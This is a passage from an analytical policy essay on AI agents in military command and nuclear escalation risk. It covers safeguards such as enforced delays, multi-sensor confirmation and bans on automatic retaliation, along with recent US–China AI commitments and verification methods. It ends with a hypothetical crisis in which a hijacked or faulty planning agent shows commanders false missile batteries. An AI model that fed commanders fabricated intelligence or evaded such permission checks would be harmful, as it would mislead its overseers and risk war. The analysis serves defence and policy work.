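Many researchers doubt that cyber attacks cause escalation. Schneider reviews studies of cyber attacks within conventional wars and of large sets of past operations, as well as wargames and survey experiments. All suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises, and some suggest that the operations calm crises.

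There are several explanations for why cyber attacks tend not to cause escalation. Most do little lasting physical damage, and they seem to provoke less anger than bombs do. Good exploits are hard to build and keep, which makes them poorly suited to coercion. Because civilian and military networks depend on each other, an attacker may also hold back for fear of wider harm. A government that wants to respond to a cyber attack without killing anyone can launch one of its own, so cyber operations may give it an alternative to a more violent response.

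Doubt about one's own systems can also encourage restraint. The teams in the wargames became more careful with nuclear weapons when they thought an enemy could interfere with those weapons. A commander who suspects that the planning cell has been deceived has a good reason to delay an attack, and the NORAD staff were right to question their screens.

This record is reassuring about the kinds of attack it contains, but Schneider and colleagues point out that there is no large collection of attacks on nuclear command systems to study. Even if a hundred thefts of files led to no war, we could infer little from them about what would happen if early-warning satellites were suddenly lost during a battle between nuclear powers. Pessimists also lack cases to support their view, because the war they fear has never happened.

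Much of the apparent disagreement comes from looking at different sides of the attack. Optimists mostly focus on the victim, and vulnerable teams in the wargames did hold back. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about the attacker, whose hidden access makes it overconfident, and the wargames support this concern too. Both effects could occur in the same crisis, with one government holding back because it doubts its systems while its rival presses forward because it has broken into them.

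The two views conflict when the victim has very little time. Doubt encourages caution when a government can wait, check and still respond. If the government believes it will lose control of its forces within minutes, the same doubt could lead it to strike or to hand the decision to a machine. The wargame gave its players about three hours for both scenarios, so its results don't show what people would do with ten minutes.

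## Choosing security measures that lower the risk of escalation

Some security measures give both sides in a crisis more time to check their information. Others protect the side that uses them but frighten the opponent, which can leave that side less safe.

| Measure | What the owner gains | What the opponent may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Second command post, backup links and a rehearsed fallback | Orders still get through after an attack | Little, if the owner builds them in peacetime |
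| Narrow permissions, protected logs and source checks | Fewer hijacked agents and false alarms | Almost nothing |
| Spying inside the opponent's command network | Possible early warning of an attack | Preparation to disable the network |
| Hidden agents that can disable that network | A chance to blunt an attack | Losing control of its forces without warning |
| Automatic retaliation | A response even if the leaders are dead | A war that starts with a software fault |

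Fallbacks and hardening do best in this comparison. A headquarters that can still send orders after losing its servers has less reason to strike early, as the threshold model showed, and its opponent gains less by attacking the servers.

Hardening a command system can still alarm an opponent. A government that no longer fears losing its command system might be more willing to start a war, and critics have long made a similar argument against missile defences. The argument is weaker for backup servers, because they protect the ability to send orders but leave cities as exposed to retaliation as before. The timing of security measures probably matters more. If staff first move into bunkers during a crisis, the opponent may think an attack is coming, so staff should rehearse the move often enough for it to look routine.

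Standing access to the opponent's command network is harder to judge. A state that has it can help calm a crisis if it finds no preparations for war. But if the opponent discovers the intrusion, it faces the cybersecurity dilemma described earlier. The state could get some of the same warning by watching fuel deliveries and rail traffic near bases, without entering the computers that issue orders, but it would know less about the opponent's plans.

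### Keeping nuclear command separate

Separate networks for nuclear and conventional command remove the danger of entanglement. They are also expensive, because full separation requires each network to have its own satellites, links and staff. In a war, conventional commanders would also lose some of the best data on incoming missiles.

A one-way link is a cheaper compromise. Its hardware can carry data in only one direction, so a warning centre could send selected data to the hypothetical planning cell, but a hijacked agent in the cell could send nothing back. The link would not help if an enemy destroyed a satellite that served both the centre and the cell.

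Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones mainly protects against an enemy that wants to avoid nuclear war but hits a nuclear system by mistake. Separation could also show an enemy exactly what to attack, though one planning a nuclear first strike would look for the nuclear links anyway. Another drawback is that a state might label ordinary systems as nuclear to protect them. For agents, the networks are easiest to separate before anyone has connected them.

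### Waiting before irreversible acts

A minimum delay gives staff time to discover that a report is false. National Security Archive material describes Bruce Blair's work on the danger that a warning failure will lead to an accidental launch if a state plans to fire its missiles before the enemy's arrive.

In a conventional war, waiting gives targets time to move. Suppose the invented cell's fusion agent reports a mobile missile launcher. Each minute, the staff have a 10% chance of detecting a false report, and a real launcher has a 3% chance of driving away.

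| Minimum delay | False reports caught | Real launchers still there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 41% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 79% | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 96% | 40% |

Extending the delay from 15 to 30 minutes catches about 16 more false reports in every 100, but loses 23 more real launchers. That loss would be worth accepting if a mistake could start a nuclear war, but not for an ordinary strike. The length of the delay should therefore depend on the action, and there should be no delay for shooting down a missile already in flight.

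An enemy who knows about the delay might try to destroy the waiting forces before it ends. A hidden submarine can wait for hours, while a missile in a known silo may have only minutes. The better a state protects its forces and links, the longer it can safely delay. The state could also announce the delay without revealing its length. Ordinary software outside the agents' control should enforce the delay.

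### Requiring independent confirmation

Leaders can also require that two different kinds of sensor, such as a heat-sensing satellite and a radar, detect an attack before they order a response. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without an attack. If the sensors err independently, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to 0.01% of those nights, but the pair detects only 81% of attacks.

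The main objection is that an enemy could prevent confirmation by destroying one of the two sensors. It helps to add a third sensor and require any two to agree, which detects 97% of attacks, with false alarms on 0.03% of nights. If the enemy destroys one sensor, the remaining two still detect 81% of attacks. These figures assume that no single decoy or hacked data centre can mislead two sensors at once.

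The software must not count a lost sensor as having detected an attack, because a satellite can go silent because of a fault as well as an attack. Leaders may still want to raise their alert level when one does so during a crisis.

### Refusing to automate retaliation

A ban on automatic retaliation keeps a fault or a forged warning from starting a war by itself. The ban matters most when leaders feel vulnerable, because some of the wargame teams planned to automate their launches in that situation.

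The drawback would come in the worst case, when an attack kills the leaders before they can respond. An enemy who expected this to work might be more willing to try it. A state can make such an attack less tempting by naming successors in advance and keeping several command posts that can each pass on an order. The successors could still make a terrible mistake, but they could also question a warning that arrived without any explosions.

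The ban should also cover smaller reactions. Software that responds to an intrusion by raising the alert level or breaking into an enemy's network could set off the escalation loop described earlier, even if no weapon fires automatically.

### Sparing the opponent's command software

An opponent that keeps control of its forces can wait and can order them to stop. If a state disables its enemy's command system, there may be nobody left who can make a ceasefire hold. A state might therefore rule out attacks on software that carries nuclear warnings or orders, and require national leaders to approve attacks on other command software.

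This restraint could lead to deaths, because blinding an enemy headquarters may be the quickest way to stop its attacks. The enemy may not show the same restraint, and neither side can see what the other has decided. Even so, a state benefits from its own restraint, because a nuclear-armed enemy that panics could attack its cities. It should decide on restraint before a crisis, because most of the wargame teams that had an exploit used it once their neighbour invaded.

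A state can avoid attacking nuclear systems only if it can identify them. Commanders may not know that an ordinary-looking data centre also processes nuclear warnings, and finding out may require spying that causes alarm. It would help to require commanders to get higher approval for an attack whenever analysts can't rule out that the target has a nuclear role.

### What the United States and China have agreed

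Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary said the same. Neither government explained how it would apply the principle. An AI system could still produce the warning on which a human bases the decision to use nuclear weapons.

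In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Both commitments appear in a White House fact sheet, quoted by Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). But Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the fact sheet does not identify who will run the channel or which incidents it is for. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the channel has no starting date and that neither side has specified what information it will share.

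Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping people in command of them. In May, he had given a narrower aim for the planned talks, which was to keep models away from non-state groups. Semafor reported that month that even supporters of talks were wary of trusting China, and that some critics thought talks could backfire.

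The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this from the same interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the second, both sides agree that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the second, narrower version, one person could approve the start of a campaign as large as Operation Epic Fury, and agents could then choose every target.

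No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the account contains nothing specific about military decisions. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text, reproduced in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI.

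| Commitment | In writing? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Yes, by both governments | Covers the final decision, not warning or planning |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, by both governments | No published triggers or operators for the channel |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | No | No agreed meaning of "major" or "involved" |
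| Three-power nuclear declaration, November 2026 | Yes, by all three | No mention of AI and no timetable |

Military channels may be more useful than the AI channel in a crisis, but they have a poor record. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but officials have rarely used it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China announced in September 2026 that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* reports that the White House left the memorandum off its own list of results, and that nobody has explained whether it would create a new hotline or set rules for using the old one.

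The United States and the Soviet Union began modestly too. The nuclear risk reduction centres they agreed in 1987 to set up in Washington and Moscow were much weaker than the joint crisis centre that three American senators had proposed in 1982, but each gave its government a fixed place to send messages. The AI channel could start with routine notices, such as the time and place of a large test of uncrewed boats, so that its operators already know each other when something goes wrong.

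UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons are politically unacceptable and that states must ban them, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a ban might not affect the invented cell, because a commander approves each of its orders, however quickly.

### What an inspector could check

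Doubts about verification have damaged agreements on things much easier to detect than software. The United States and the Soviet Union paused nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists uncertainty about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems that troubled the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

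An inspector could compare an installed program with an agreed version by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A match shows only what was on one computer at one moment, and the owner could replace the program an hour later or run a different one in another building. A secure chip could keep reporting which program is running, but the inspector would have to trust the chip's maker. The owner would also reveal to a likely enemy which version to attack.

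Hashes could be more useful after an accident. Suppose each side records every approval in a log and sends the other the log's hash each night, but keeps the log itself. If a drone later crosses the border, its owner can show the opponent that day's log, and the opponent can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten the log since. This would not establish that the log was complete or accurate, or that the officer who approved the flight had thought about it.

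Physical arrangements and behaviour are easier to check than software. Inspectors could see that a nuclear command post has its own antennas, or that a link has hardware that sends data in only one direction. Ships' crews can see how close another vessel comes. The Chinese and US militaries already have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and met in Shanghai in November to review how those rules were working, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A new rule could require uncrewed boats to stay at least a fixed distance from crewed warships, which each side could check by radar without knowing what software steers the boats.

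### Locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent

States have sometimes wanted an enemy to have better security. In the early 1960s, the United States introduced permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It let the Soviet Union learn of the idea because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed Americans.

The United States was more cautious about the details. In the 1990s it refused a Chinese request for help with such locks because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. When it helped Pakistan with nuclear security after 2001, Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A state would have even more reason to worry about security software offered by its enemy, since a backdoor is easier to hide in a large program than in a lock.

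The comparison with agents also fails because a lock does not help its owner fight, whereas better protection for an enemy's planning agents would make its army more effective as well as less accident-prone. It would also close routes that its opponent's spies may be using. A defence against prompt injection may also fail once attackers study it, while a lock can stay in service for years.

These differences favour sharing general methods. Each side could explain why permission checks should run outside the model, or how to show a commander the exact order an agent is about to send. Researchers have already published such methods, which don't depend on secrecy, much as encryption can stay secure when everyone knows the method but not the key. The same reasoning doesn't apply to detector settings and examples of successful attacks, which an enemy could use immediately. The case for sharing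 is strongest for systems near nuclear forces, where one side's mistake could destroy both.

Trump has resisted technical openness, telling reporters in September "I'm not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That lead is a reasonable objection to sharing models, but a weaker objection to explaining safeguards that are already public. Experts outside government could also do some of the explaining. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a nuclear security dialogue in which American and Chinese experts have met several times since 2018, including while official channels were down.

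### A compromised agent during a crisis

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. The following scenario uses the invented cell. Two nuclear-armed states are disputing their border. At 21:00 an analyst discovers that the fusion agent's map has been showing six enemy missile batteries that no report or sensor supports. Because of this map, the headquarters has sent 40 ammunition trucks towards the border, and the government has put its air force on higher alert. The opponent or a third country may have hijacked the agent, or a bad update may have caused the error.

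The analyst tells the commander, and the commander phones everyone who has used the map, including neighbouring headquarters, allies and the national leaders. The officers responsible for nuclear forces need to hear within minutes, even if their computers are separate, because the false batteries may have convinced them that an attack was likely. The commander should say that no evidence supports six of the batteries on the map and that analysts are checking the rest of it. A vague warning that the enemy has penetrated the command system could make the leaders think the war has begun.

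While technical staff isolate the agent, the commander suspends orders that depend on the map. The trucks stop at the next safe place. The leaders pause any automatic response to the opponent's alert level. They also pause new intrusions into the opponent's networks, including attempts to trace the attacker there. Air defence and patrols continue, and a drone inspects the six places. Standing everything down would be dangerous, because whoever planted the false batteries may be waiting for that.

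The leaders then have to decide whether to tell the opponent, which can see the trucks, that the movement was a mistake. An admission might reveal weakness, but silence leaves the opponent to guess. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 20% chance that the trucks are preparing an attack. A message changes this only a little, because an attacker might send the same one. If 90% of innocent governments and 60% of attackers would send it, the chance falls to 14%. Stopping the trucks is more convincing. If the leaders also do that, and 80% of innocent governments and 10% of attackers would do the same, the chance falls from 14% to 2%.

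The message should therefore refer to something the opponent can see. The government might say that an error in its information caused the movement, that the trucks have stopped, and that it has full control of its forces. "An error in its information" is true whether the cause was an attack or a bad update. The government should not describe the agent or accuse anyone yet. It should also close the intruder's access before it calls, because the opponent, if responsible, might otherwise use that access one last time.

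A senior officer should call on a line that bypasses the command software and prove their identity with a code agreed in peacetime, since an intruder might also forge a message. The officer should try the military line first and have the embassy ready to deliver the same words if nobody answers. If these were the United States and China, the AI incident channel might not fit this case, because officials discussed uncontrolled agents and attacks by non-state groups before the September summit, and at 21:00 nobody knows whether this is either of those.

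At 23:00 the drone finds that two of the six batteries are real. The commander may need the ammunition after all. If the trucks start again, the government should first tell the opponent that its earlier assurance no longer holds. Otherwise, the opponent will have little reason to believe the government's next assurance.
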